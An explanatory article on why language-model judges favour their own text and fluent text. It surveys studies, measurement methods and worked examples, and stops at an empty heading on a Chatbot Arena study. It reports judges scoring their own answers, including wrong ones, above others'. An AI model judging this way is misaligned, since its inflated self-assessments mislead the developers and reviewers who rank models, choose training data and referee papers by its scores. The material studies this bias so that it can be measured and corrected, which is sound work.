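# Why language models prefer their own text and fluent text

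## What does it mean for a model to prefer its own text or fluent text?

A large language model is a computer program that predicts text. Given some words, it assigns a probability to each possible next word, and it writes by repeatedly drawing the next word from those probabilities. People also use these models to grade writing. They ask a model to score an answer, a summary or a scientific paper, or to pick the better of two texts. A model used this way is called a *model judge*, or a *model reviewer* when the text is a scientific paper. Since 2023, researchers have found that many judges give favorable scores to their own text and to text that merely reads well. They disagree about the cause and about how far the texts deserve those scores.

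An example from *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2025) shows the difficulty. A user asked for a list of blue items. OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo listed blue jeans, blueberries and a blue pen, among others. The stronger GPT-4 explained that a language model cannot see the objects around the user before giving its list. The human rater preferred the plain list. When the two models acted as judges, each chose its own answer, so GPT-3.5-Turbo agreed with the human rater and GPT-4 did not. GPT-4 looks like the biased one only when the choices are compared with an outside estimate of quality (a *gold judgment*, here the human's vote).

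In this literature, "prefer" describes only a pattern in scores. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) define *self-preference* as a model favouring its own outputs over texts from other models and from people. They use "self" in a purely empirical sense, so a model can favour its own text even if it cannot identify the text as its own.

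### How a model judge works

A judge is usually an ordinary chat model with special instructions. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) contains a set of instructions that later researchers reused. In the pairwise version, the model receives a user's question and two answers, A and B. Its instructions are to be impartial, weigh qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy, depth and level of detail, ignore the answers' length and order, explain its view briefly, and then print a code for A, B or a tie. In the single-answer version, it receives one answer and prints a rating from 1 to 10.

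Pairwise judging requires many comparisons, since ten models make 45 pairs for every question. Single ratings require fewer judgments, but they can miss small differences and they shift more when the judge changes. Researchers who want a finer measure than the verdict look at the probabilities behind it. Wataoka and colleagues took the probabilities a judge assigned to printing "A" and to printing "B", and rescaled them to add up to one. A judge with 0.6 on A and 0.2 on B thus gives A a score of 0.75.

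The order of the answers strongly affects a model's verdict. Zheng and colleagues had models judge pairs of very similar GPT-3.5 answers, then swapped the order and had them judge again. GPT-4 kept its verdict 65% of the time, and Claude-v1, an early Anthropic model, 24% of the time. Careful experimenters therefore run every pair in both orders and average the results.

Developers use judges to rank models and choose training examples, and they use a related kind of scorer, the reward model, to steer training directly. Scientific conferences have also begun to use model reviewers. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, report that the artificial intelligence conference AAAI-26 gave each of 22,977 papers one clearly labelled AI review, at less than a dollar apiece. These reviews did not include scores or replace any human reviewers. Dudík (2026), in *Use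 and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, reports that among surveyed reviewers for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026 who were banned from using language models, 22.5% admitted using one anyway.

Experimenters get scores from a model reviewer by asking for them. The prompt in *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) instructs the model to act as a reviewer for ICLR 2026, another machine-learning conference, includes the conference's reviewing advice, and requires numerical ratings, including one for the reviewer's own confidence. Such systems can also write very good comments. In *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, King and Worthington (2026) found AI reviews better than those of well-paid human experts on every measure they could construct. But a reviewer that writes excellent comments can still score one author's prose too highly.

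### Training, families and perplexity

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, divide language model training into three stages. In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text, most of it from the web. *Instruction tuning* continues that training on examples of requests with suitable responses. *Preference alignment* then uses pairs of responses, one marked as accepted and the other as rejected, usually by a person, to push the model towards the accepted kind. Everything after pretraining is called *post-training*. A *model family* is a set of models from one developer or lineage, such as Meta's Llama or Alibaba's Qwen, and its members usually share much of their data and training method.

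Pretraining also supplies the measure on which one of the main explanations rests. Models read text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Perplexity* measures how surprising a text is to a given model. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p_i\right)$$

Here $n$ is the number of tokens and $p_i$ is the probability the model assigned to token $i$ based on the tokens before it. For example, if a text has four tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, the negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39, 0.69 and 1.39. Their average is 1.04, so the perplexity is the exponential of 1.04, or about 2.8. A second text, with probabilities 0.1, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.2, has an average of 1.96 and a perplexity of about 7.1. These perplexities are roughly equivalent to choosing among three equally likely tokens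 at each step of the first text and seven at each step of the second.

Perplexity depends on both the text and the model, so the same paragraph can be predictable to one model and surprising to another. Jurafsky and Martin warn against comparing perplexities across models that split text into tokens differently. A low perplexity doesn't mean that a text is good or true, since a cliché scores low and a fluent false statement can too. A model writes by picking tokens to which it assigns high probability, so its own text tends to have low perplexity for it. Text from related models also tends to have lower perplexity. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) reports an average log-probability per token of −0.69 for text from the judge's own model family and −1.38 for text from other families, which correspond to perplexities of about 2 and 4.

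### "Self-enhancement bias"

Zheng and colleagues were among the first to ask whether model judges favour their own answers. They collected answers to 80 questions from six models, then had model judges and 58 people, most of them graduate students, vote on which answers were better. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the human voters 85% of the time, slightly more often than the human voters agreed with one another (81%).

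Zheng and colleagues then compared how often each model won under each judge. GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10% higher than the human voters gave it, and Claude-v1 gave itself one 25% higher. GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. They called the effect "self-enhancement bias", a term from social psychology, but concluded that their study could not settle whether it exists, because the judges also favoured some other models, the data were few and the differences were small. A controlled test would require rewriting an answer in another model's style while keeping its quality exactly the same, and they saw no easy way to do that.

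They had cleaner evidence of a preference for longer answers. They took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 reword the items without adding information, and placed the reworded list in front of the original. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 wrongly preferred the padded version 91% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 9% of the time. *InspectorRAGet* (2024), which presents a tool for inspecting evaluations, reports that in the same collection of votes, longer answers won more often with both human voters and GPT-4.

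### Four effects that are easy to confuse

A raised win rate like GPT-4's could mean that the judge favours text from that exact model, from any OpenAI model, or from any language model, or that it favours a style of writing GPT-4 happens to have.

The *own-model premium* is the extra score a model gives its own text, after allowing for the text's quality and how high that model's scores tend to be. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) measured it by keeping the text fixed and changing the judge. Eight recent models each answered 620 questions from practising physicians, then each ranked all eight anonymous answers to every question. On average, a model placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other seven judges did. Claude Opus 5 ranked itself above its rivals in 99.4% of comparisons, but the panel also put it first by a wide margin, so most of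 those wins were deserved. Qwen 3.5 122B ranked itself above its rivals in only 30.2% of comparisons, but it still ranked its weak answers 0.73 positions higher than the panel did. These comparisons rely on other models' rankings because the physicians' check was not yet complete.

The *family premium* is the extra score a text gets from a different model of the same developer or lineage, measured in the same way. Ansari and colleagues could not isolate it because their family averages include the model that wrote the answer. Awuni and colleagues isolated it in an experiment where no judge scored its own output. Across four families of openly available models, a text's share of support was 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points higher from a judge of the same family than from judges of the other three. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) reports a similar result for judges of image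 descriptions, with a positive preference in nine of twelve pairings between different Qwen-based models.

The *shared preference for model text* is the tendency of models to rate model-written text above human-written text, whichever model wrote it. Panickssery and colleagues saw signs of it in summaries of news articles. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 each favoured their own summary most strongly when the alternative came from a person. When the three models scored summaries one at a time, they also tended, with one exception, to rate the human summaries below the models' summaries. No people rated the summaries, so the human-written ones may simply have been worse.

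*Fluency bias* is a judge's tendency to reward smooth, conventional or confident wording regardless of content. *Style over Substance?* (2026) rewrote 504 papers submitted to ICLR 2026 in more hesitant language, and all six of its model reviewers scored the hesitant versions below the originals. More confident wording raised scores from GPT-5.5 and Gemma 3, lowered them from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and made no clear difference to the other two. However, a hedge is arguably part of what a paper claims, and a reviewer may reasonably think less of a result whose authors sound unsure of it.

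An invented example shows how the four differ. A model called A1 judges five texts of equal merit, and an unbiased judge would give each a 6. A2 is from the same model family as A1, and B1 comes from another company. Only the last text has polished wording.

| A1's only bias | A1's own text | A2's text | B1's text | Human text, plain | Human text, polished |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own-model premium | 7 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
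| Family premium | 6 | 7 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Shared preference for model text | 7 | 7 | 7 | 6 | 6 |
| Fluency bias | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 7 |

The family premium looks odd on its own, but it could arise if A1 were a small model that had learned to imitate its larger sibling. With the shared preference, A1 gives its own text a 7, but so would a judge from any other company, so comparing judges on that text would show no premium. An experimenter therefore finds the two premiums by comparing how different judges score one text, and finds the shared preference and fluency bias by comparing how one judge scores different texts. Outside an invented table, the effects overlap because models often write in the polished manner that a fluency-biased judge rewards.

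Real judges also lack some of these effects. Of the 20 models in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026), eight favoured their own text, nine were biased against it and three showed no detectable bias either way. After using human scores to control for quality, *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) reports no detectable tendency for judges to favour answers from their own model family, based on answers from Llama, Qwen and Sarvam models.

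The nine models marked themselves down, but all eight in Ansari and colleagues' study favoured themselves. Part of this conflict probably comes from how preference was measured. In Ansari and colleagues' data, GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower on a five-point scale than the other judges did, but ranked them 2.22 positions higher, because it marked all answers harshly and its own less so.

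### The competing explanations

Several accounts of these effects are in play, and more than one can hold for the same judge.

- A judge gives higher marks to text it finds predictable, and its own text is usually the most predictable of all.
- A judge can tell its own output from other text, and this recognition raises the score.
- Models learn from overlapping data, and sometimes from one another's output, so they come to share both a style of writing and a taste for it.
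- Preference training rewards surface features such as confidence, tidy structure and length, and the judge goes on to reward them in whatever it reads.
- The preference is earned, because the text the judge favours really is better.
- The preference is noise: a judge that is unsure of the right answer will sometimes pick its own worse text by chance, and anyone who counts only those cases will see favouritism.

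## How much of the measured preference is bias?

Bias is one possible reason that a judge scores its own answers above other models' answers, but there are others. Its answers may be better. It may give high scores to all answers, so that its scores for itself look high next to other judges' scores. Or it may be guessing on questions it cannot answer, and so pick its own wrong answer by chance. Researchers have developed several ways to correct for these effects, and doing so removes most of the measured preference.

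### Separating the writer, the judge and the premium

One approach is to have several models write answers, have several models judge all of them, and then split each score into parts:

$$\text{score} = \text{mean} + \text{writer effect} + \text{judge effect} + \text{own-model premium}$$

The writer effect is how far above or below average a model's texts score across judges. The judge effect, or leniency, is how far above or below average a judge scores texts overall. The premium applies only when a model judges its own text.

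In an invented example, models A, B and C answer the same questions. A and B then each judge A's answers against C's, and B's answers against C's. The table shows how often each judge chose A's or B's answers over C's.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Writer A's text | 80% | 75% |
| Writer B's text | 60% | 65% |

Judge A chooses its own text 20 points more often than B's. But judge B also chooses A's text more often than its own, which suggests that A writes better answers. The numbers fit a mean of 67.5, writer effects of +7.5 for A and −7.5 for B, no difference in leniency between the judges, and a premium of 5 for a judge's own text. So 15 of judge A's 20 points come from better answers and 5 from the premium. Judge B has the same premium, even though it chooses A's text more often.

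Leniency can distort the comparison between judges too. Suppose judge A also rated C's answers poorly and so chose against C ten points more often, giving 90% and 70%. On A's text, judge A would then be 15 points above judge B. On B's text, where judge A has no premium to give, it would still be 5 points above judge B. Half the difference between those two gaps is again 5:

$$\text{premium} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(90-75)-(70-65)\right] = 5$$

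This calculation assumes that both judges have the same premium. The original four percentages would fit equally well if judge A had a premium of 10, judge B had none, and judge A graded 5 points more harshly. Researchers need more judges and more writers to tell these cases apart.

Awuni and colleagues' panel shows that raw gaps can be a misleading measure of bias. Each judge divided a fixed amount of support among four model families, so leniency could not affect the result. The Qwen judge had a raw gap of 16.0 points in favour of its own family, while the Yi judge's gap was −0.4, which made Qwen look strongly biased and Yi fair. But these gaps closely followed the families' overall strength, with a correlation of 0.95. When Awuni and colleagues held the writer fixed and compared judges, Qwen and Yi had the same family premium of 7.6 points.

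*DistressBench* (2026), which tests how models respond to people in crisis, had three judges score 25 models. Llama 4 Maverick gave its own family much higher scores than the other judges did, but leniency explained the gap. Maverick was the most lenient judge, scoring everything 0.075 above the average, while the other two scored below it. Once the researchers corrected for that leniency, the premium it gave its own family was −0.009, and it ranked itself last of the 25.

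Other studies still find self-preference after similar corrections, though not in every judge. *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026) tested four judges on simulated customer complaints and adjusted for their different use of the rating scale. Each judge still gave its largest advantage to its own model family, though the effect was by far the smallest for GPT-5. *M-GATE* (2026), a translation benchmark, compared each judge's score with the other two judges' scores for the same response. Google's judge favoured Google's models, while Anthropic's and OpenAI's judges showed little or no self-preference. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found no significant average self-preference across ten judges after allowing for differences between them, but those differences were large.

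The premium also doesn't simply increase with ability. In the medical study by Ansari and colleagues, the two GPT judges had the largest premiums, but the panel ranked their answers second and fourth.

The measured bias also depends on which judges are used for comparison. *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark built from real requests to scientific agents, takes the gap between the scores a judge gives itself and those it gives others, then subtracts the same gap in the scores its peers give. In the invented example this gives (80 − 60) − (75 − 65) = 10, twice the true premium, because judge B favours its own text, which narrows the gap in B's scores. Two of K-Bench's three judges were also contestants. One of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, ranked its sibling GPT-5.6 Luna second of nine models, while both other judges ranked Luna fourth. K-Bench could not determine whether this was a family premium or a disagreement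 about quality, and recommends removing contestants from the panel or adding enough neutral judges to outvote them.

### Subtracting a gold judgment

Another option is to measure quality from outside the group of competing models. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, compare a judge's verdicts with gold judgments. They assume that a judge chooses its own answer with probability $\sigma(\delta + b)$, where $\delta$ is the difference in quality between the two answers, $b$ is the judge's bias, and $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ turns any number into a probability. An unbiased judge would choose the same answer with probability $\sigma(\delta)$. Their bias score is the average difference over all questions:

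$$\text{bias score} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sigma(\delta + b) - \sigma(\delta)\right]$$

In practice, this is the percentage of questions on which the judge picks its own answer, minus the percentage on which the gold judges pick that same answer. Three models from other families (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3) voted to produce the gold judgments.

In one pairing, the gold judges chose Qwen2.5-72B's answers over those of Llama-3.1-70B 54.5% of the time. By that standard, Qwen underrated itself by 2.2 points, choosing its own answers 52.3% of the time, and Llama overrated itself by 4.5 points, choosing Qwen's answers 50.0% of the time. Without the gold judges, Qwen would seem to favour itself slightly, because it chose its own answers more often than Llama chose them.

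The method depends on the gold judges being right. In a check on 100 pairs of answers, they agreed with human annotators 74% of the time. The stronger model's overall win rate was similar under both, at 66% and 63%, because many of the disagreements cancelled out.

Simple subtraction also assumes that the judge and the gold standard use the scoring scale in the same way. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, relax this assumption with a regression. Leaving out constants for the overall mean and for the quality being rated, it is

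$$\text{judge's score} = \delta_j + \beta_j \times \text{human score} + \gamma_j\,[\text{own text}] + \lambda_j\,[\text{sibling's text}] + \text{error}$$

Here $\delta_j$ is the leniency of judge $j$, and $\beta_j$ is how closely its scores follow human scores. The last two coefficients are the own-model premium, which applies only to texts the judge wrote, and the family premium, which applies only to texts from its model family. For example, if a judge has no leniency, a $\beta_j$ of 0.8 and an own-model premium of 0.25, it would give an answer that people rate at 0.5 a score of 0.65 if it wrote the answer itself and 0.40 if an unrelated model did.

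Spiliopoulou and colleagues applied this to nine models' answers to 596 prompts, with three trained people rating every answer. The GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers, two older Claude models showed almost no bias, and Llama 3 8B underrated its own. Part of this pattern could be an artefact, because the regression has no separate term for which model wrote the answer. If the human raters miss a real difference in quality, the analysis counts it as bias, which would make strong models appear to favour their own answers and weak models appear to underrate theirs. The raters often gave identical scores, but their agreement beyond chance was low (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.28, where 1 is perfect agreement), so they may well have missed some differences.

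A more serious problem with gold judgments is that they can make a weak judge's random choices look like bias. Chen, Wang and colleagues paired Qwen2.5 models of different sizes with Llama-3.1-70B. The bias score was 41.7 points for the 0.5-billion-parameter model and only 2.1 for the 14-billion-parameter model, and they concluded that larger models are fairer judges. But a judge that chose at random would pick its own answer half the time. If the gold judges picked that answer only 8% of the time, the random judge would get a bias score of 42 points without favouring its own answers.

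### Comparing texts of equal quality

When two texts are equally good, an unbiased judge should pick each about half the time, so a judge that guesses should no longer appear to favour its own text. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, the study that found eight judges favouring their own text and nine disfavouring it, used such pairs. Twenty models answered 100 everyday requests, and two other models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored every answer from 0 to 10. The researchers treated two answers as equally good if their average scores differed by at most 0.25. In one such pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2 Thinking both recommended cleaning a showerhead by tying a bag of vinegar around it.

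Each judge saw each pair of answers in both orders. The researchers counted how often the judge chose its own answer in both orders, then subtracted a baseline measured on pairs written by other models. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer both times in 74.1% of pairs, against a baseline of 43.4%, for a bias of +30.7 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 19.3% of pairs, against a baseline of 42.2%, for a bias of −22.9 points.

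The researchers also gave each of the 20 models pairs in which one answer was clearly better. Seven models picked the better answer less than 80% of the time, and some of these did little better than chance. Among the other 13, six favoured themselves, five disfavoured themselves and two showed no significant bias, so poor judgement doesn't explain why the models' biases run in different directions.

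However, the baseline removes less than the researchers intended. They meant it to cancel general preferences for a style or length. For each pair of other models' answers, it measures how often the judge chose a designated answer in both orders. But the definition includes every pair twice, with each answer designated once, so a consistent choice of either answer counts once out of two. The baseline is therefore half the rate at which the judge gives consistent verdicts, regardless of which style the judge prefers. It corrects for sensitivity to order, but if a judge favours bulleted lists and also writes them, that preference still counts as self-preference.

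The pairs are also equal only according to GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so a negative score for Claude could mean that it undervalues its own text or that those two models overvalue it. The method has some support from human experts, who agreed with its automatic classification of which answers were equal 79.8% of the time on deliberately difficult cases.

### Questions with checkable answers

A program can check the answers to mathematics problems, multiple-choice questions and programming tasks, which avoids disputes about quality. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) had 11 models judge their own answers to such questions against those of seven other models. They measured the judges' accuracy using only pairs in which exactly one answer was correct.

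Models that solved more problems also chose their own answers more often, with correlations between 0.77 and 0.82 across the three kinds of task. When Qwen2.5-72B chose its own solution to a mathematics problem, that solution was correct 96.6% of the time. For the strongest Llama model, the figure was 95.2%. Most of the self-preference of strong models on these tasks was therefore justified.

But when Qwen2.5-72B was the judge and its own answer was wrong, it still chose that answer 86% of the time in mathematics and 73% of the time on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions. Stronger models tended to choose their own wrong answers more often.

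These results are compatible. Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs, and its own answer is correct in 90 and wrong in 10. It chooses its own answer in 88 of the 90 and in 8 of the 10. Then 92% of its 96 votes for itself are correct, even though it chooses 80% of its own wrong answers. A strong judge gives few wrong answers, so its votes for them have little effect on the overall percentage.

Even so, choosing a wrong answer does not show that the judge favours its own writing. A model that gets a problem wrong may repeat the mistake while judging, and would then choose the wrong answer no matter who wrote it.

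Guey and Bougault (2026), in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, used checkable tasks to test whether models resist corrections to their own work. Models wrote drafts under simple rules, such as using only capital letters or including a certain word. When a draft broke a rule, a program confirmed that a small edit would fix it without breaking another rule. The model that wrote the draft then accepted or rejected the edit in the same conversation, and a model from another family judged the same edit in a new conversation.

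Across 85 drafts from four mid-sized models, authors rejected 15.3% of the good edits and outsiders rejected 20.4%. The difference was −5.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval −12.9 to +2.7), so the experiment found no sign that authors defend their drafts. When authors did reject a good edit, 38 of their 39 stated reasons were flaws in the edit, such as a new name that spoiled a limerick's rhyme.

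Some outsiders were stricter than others, which affected this result. The four authors rejected between 13.7% and 17.5% of the edits to their own drafts, while outsiders rejected between 8.8% and 43.6%. Guey and Bougault warn that they could not exclude effects smaller than about 13 points, and most premiums in the panel studies are smaller than that. The task was also a weak test of whether judges favour their own style. A corrected draft is still almost entirely the author's own text, so a judge with that bias would have little reason to prefer the uncorrected version.

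### Swapping in another model's wrong answer

A judge that is guessing or repeating its own mistake should be just as likely to choose a wrong answer written by another model as one it wrote itself. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov et al., ICML 2026) introduces a control based on this idea, called the evaluator quality baseline.

They begin with the probability $s_J(x, o_J, o_R)$ that judge $J$ votes for its own answer $o_J$ over a reference answer $o_R$ to question $x$. Averaged over questions, this is the judge's self-preference score. Subtracting the share of questions on which the judge's answer really is better gives its overall bias:

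$$\text{Bias} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[s_J(x, o_J, o_R)\right] - \text{Acc}$$

They then split the bias into two parts:

$$\text{Bias} = (1-\text{Acc}) \times \text{ILSP} - \text{Acc} \times (1-\text{LSP})$$

Legitimate self-preference (LSP) is the judge's average probability of voting for its own answer when that answer is better. Illegitimate self-preference (ILSP) is the same probability when its answer is worse. Suppose a judge's answer is better 70% of the time, and the judge votes for itself with probability 0.9 when its answer is better and 0.5 when it is worse. Wrong votes for itself add 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 to its share of the votes, and wrong votes against itself subtract 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07, so its overall bias is 0.08. Earlier studies treated a judge's wrong votes for itself as evidence of favouritism.

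Roytburg and colleagues instead found another model $K$ whose answer to the same question was also worse than the reference. They put this answer in place of the judge's own and asked the judge to vote again. The difference between the two votes is

$$\text{excess}(x) = P(\text{vote for own answer}) - P(\text{vote for } K\text{'s answer})$$

If the judge votes for its own wrong answer with probability 0.50 and for the other model's wrong answer with probability 0.45, only the difference of 0.05 depends on who wrote the answer. The researchers averaged this difference over all suitable questions and tested whether it was above zero with a paired t-test. When several models had given inferior answers to a question, the researchers averaged the votes for those answers.

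The test was applied to 37,448 evaluations, repeating four earlier experiments with 16 models and nine datasets. The table gives some of the results. The last column shows how much more likely the judge was to vote for its own inferior answer than for another model's.

| Judge | Task | Probability of voting for own inferior answer | Excess over another model's inferior answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | General requests | 49.8% | −0.2 points |
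| Llama 3.1 8B | Mathematics | 32.9% | −4.7 points |
| Gemma 2 9B | General requests | 43.5% | +22.9 points |
| Qwen2.5 72B | Multiple choice (MMLU) | 62.0% | +19.3 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Multiple choice (MMLU) | 65.4% | +23.3 points |
| GPT-4 | News summaries (XSum) | 47.2% | −22.8 points |

The smallest Qwen model chose an inferior answer about half the time, whether or not it had written that answer. It was in effect choosing at random, although it had looked extremely biased when Chen, Wang and colleagues compared its choices with gold judgments. Some larger models were still substantially more likely to choose an inferior answer when they had written it themselves.

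On average, Roytburg and colleagues attribute 89.6% of the measured self-preference to the judges' uncertainty. This figure is a share of the effect's size, but the plain-language summary on the conference page for *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* wrongly describes it as the share of reported instances that lack real favouritism. The result is less drastic when counted by experiment, since 44% showed no bias or a negative one, and about half of the earlier findings remained statistically significant.

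The average also includes reductions above 100%, which occur whenever a judge prefers another model's inferior answer to its own, as GPT-4 did with news summaries. Across the 50 combinations of judge and dataset in the published results that don't involve news summaries, judges voted for their own inferior answers with an average probability of about 39%, and the swap left an excess of about 5 percentage points.

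The comparison is fair only if the replacement answer is about as bad as the judge's own, and two answers can both be worse than the reference without being equally bad. This problem may be serious for the news summaries, where the replacements for GPT-4's text came from newer models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B. If their summaries were better than GPT-4's, though still worse than the reference, that could explain why GPT-4 preferred them. Across all the experiments, however, judges and their replacements had similar overall success rates (a correlation of 0.85), and leaving out replacements from the judge's own family changed the results little.

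Roytburg and colleagues also ran a stricter version on the checkable tasks, using only replacements that reached the same wrong answer as the judge. Averaged over the three datasets, Qwen2.5-72B still favored its own text by 7.9 points, compared with 12.8 points when they allowed any wrong answer. Its mistaken view of the right answer therefore doesn't explain all of its preference, and something else about its own text also raised the score. However, the estimates for strong models come from small samples. Qwen2.5-72B had only 20 usable errors in mathematics and 50 on MMLU.

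The baseline also casts doubt on a proposed remedy, step-by-step reasoning. Chen, Wei and colleagues had found that judges defended their errors less often when they reasoned this way before voting. This benefit was inconsistent after the swap, so reasoning may make judges more accurate without making them more impartial. On mathematics problems, for instance, Qwen2.5-7B had an excess of 18.9 points with reasoning and 9.4 points without it.

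### What the controls can remove by mistake

A control can also subtract real bias, because most of these methods use other models to judge text quality. If all models overrate model-written text by the same amount, the two-way model counts the excess as a writer effect, as if the text were better. Gold judgments from a panel of models contain the same error, and so do pairs that models have classed as equal. The M-GATE researchers acknowledge this limit in their own comparison of three judges. Detecting a shared bias requires human ratings or checked answers, though human raters may also reward fluent prose.

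The swap used by Roytburg and colleagues has a similar limitation. It replaces one model's wrong answer with another's, and both may be fluent, confident and neatly laid out. If the judge votes for an answer because of those features, it will do so in both versions, and their effect will cancel out of the difference. The experiment therefore shows that most of these votes don't depend on whether the judge wrote the answer, but it doesn't establish that those votes come from uncertainty. Roytburg and colleagues offer some evidence that they do, since judges were about equally unsure when voting on their own wrong answers and on other models'. But a shared preference for a certain style could also produce that result.

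Chen, Wei and colleagues measured judging accuracy and unearned preference only where one answer was right and the other wrong. When both answers are right, a judge has little except presentation to go on, so a bias towards style would have the most influence. Essays and scientific papers are closer to this case than to a multiple-choice question, because they rarely have one checkable answer.

Even with a perfect gold standard, the same bias can look large in one experiment and small in another. In the model used by Chen, Wang and colleagues, when two answers are equally good, a bias of $b = 0.5$ raises the judge's probability of choosing its own answer from 50% to 62%. If its answer is much better, with $\delta = 3$, the same bias raises the probability only from 95% to 97%. A strong judge paired with weak rivals can therefore look nearly impartial, because it would choose its own answer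 almost every time even without bias.

The preference that remains after these controls is usually a few points, but it differs widely between judges. The larger Qwen2.5 models and Llama 3.3 70B favour their own wrong answers to multiple-choice questions even after the swap, while the smallest Llama model disfavours its own. The family premium that Awuni and colleagues measured did not shrink when they added human ratings to the analysis. An explanation of self-preference has to show why judges differ and why they also favour some text they did not write.

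## Do judges favour text because they find it predictable?

One explanation of self-preference, the *familiarity account*, is that judges favour predictable text. A model's own writing is usually predictable to it, so a judge with this bias will favour its own writing even if it can't recognise it. On this account, self-preference is a special case of fluency bias. The account could also explain the family premium, because the writing of related models is predictable to a judge too.

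If judges favour text because they find it predictable, they should choose predictable answers equally often whether they or another model wrote them. This can be tested with pairs of equally good answers in which the judge finds one much more predictable.

Researchers have good evidence that models find their own text predictable. They have much weaker evidence that this predictability is what raises the score.

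### Is a model's own text predictable to it?

Wataoka and colleagues calculated the perplexity of chatbot answers under six openly available models. All six had a lower average perplexity for their own answers than for other models' answers.

*Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) examines how this familiarity develops. The researchers followed two families of small open models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, through training and had the model at each stage write short stories. For each story, they calculated the average negative log-probability per token (the logarithm of perplexity) under the family's fully trained model and subtracted the same figure for the base model, which had only been pretrained. A negative result means that post-training made the story more predictable to the model.

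For OLMo-2, the average was +0.43 for the base model's stories, −0.12 for stories written after instruction tuning and −0.57 for stories written after preference alignment. Zephyr's stories followed the same order. Post-training therefore changed how the models wrote and made the new style more familiar to them.

Some of this familiarity extends to other developers' models. When Nik Khah and Bahreini repeated the calculation with the other family's models, the results for individual stories were similar, with correlations of 0.68 and 0.80. Removing this shared part left most of the change across OLMo-2's training stages and a little under half of Zephyr's.

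Newer models' writing is fairly predictable even to GPT-2, a small model from 2019. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) had three models rewrite personal narratives that had an average GPT-2 perplexity of 22.8. The average fell to 17.7 in GPT-5.4's rewrites, 20.7 in Claude Sonnet's and 21.8 in Gemini 3.1 Pro's. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) reports an average GPT-2 perplexity of 30.2 for machine text and 40.0 for human text in a sample of 200 texts, though the two groups overlapped widely. Predictability could therefore raise a judge's scores for text from other companies' models as well as for its own.

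### Early evidence from 2024

*Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara, 2024) compared GPT-4's ratings of news summaries with those of human experts. Sixteen systems had each summarised the same 100 articles. The researchers measured perplexity with a version of GPT-3, the closest available substitute for GPT-4.

The summaries that GPT-4 rated 5 out of 5 for coherence had an average perplexity of 5.34, compared with 8.15 for those it rated 2. For the experts' ratings, the averages were 6.36 and 6.80. Both tended to prefer predictable summaries, but GPT-4's ratings followed perplexity much more closely.

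GPT-4 also tended to give higher ratings to summaries when the original articles had lower perplexity. Summaries it rated 5 for coherence came from articles with an average perplexity of 6.51, and those it rated 2 came from articles with an average of 8.32. The experts' ratings showed no such pattern. A predictable article doesn't make its summary more coherent, so this looks like bias. However, a predictable article may also lead to a predictable summary, and we can't tell from these averages whether the predictability of the article or of the summary affected GPT-4.

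Ohi, Kaneko and colleagues (2024), in *Likelihood-based Mitigation of Evaluation Bias in Large Language Models*, tested whether judges overrate probable text compared with human raters. Their measure is a rank correlation, $\rho$:

$$\text{bias score} = \rho\left(\log P(\text{text}),\ \text{judge's score} - \text{human score}\right)$$

A bias score of 1 means the judge's overrating rises in step with the text's probability, and 0 means the two are unrelated. Ohi and colleagues tested judges on sentences written from structured data and on corrections of ungrammatical sentences. Llama 2 13B scored 0.17 and 0.21 on these tasks, and GPT-3.5 scored 0.38 and 0.43.

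On the sentences written from data, GPT-3.5's bias was stronger for relevance (0.43) than for fluency (0.26). Improbable wording can be a flaw in fluency, but it has little to do with whether a sentence is relevant.

The results are less clear about whether judges favour text because it resembles their own style. Ohi and colleagues couldn't obtain GPT-3.5's token probabilities, so they used Llama 2's instead. GPT-3.5 still showed the stronger bias, which suggests that being predictable to models in general may have been enough to produce it. They also used the probability of the whole text rather than the average per token. Longer texts have lower total probabilities, so part of the effect could come from length.

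### The Chatbot Arena study

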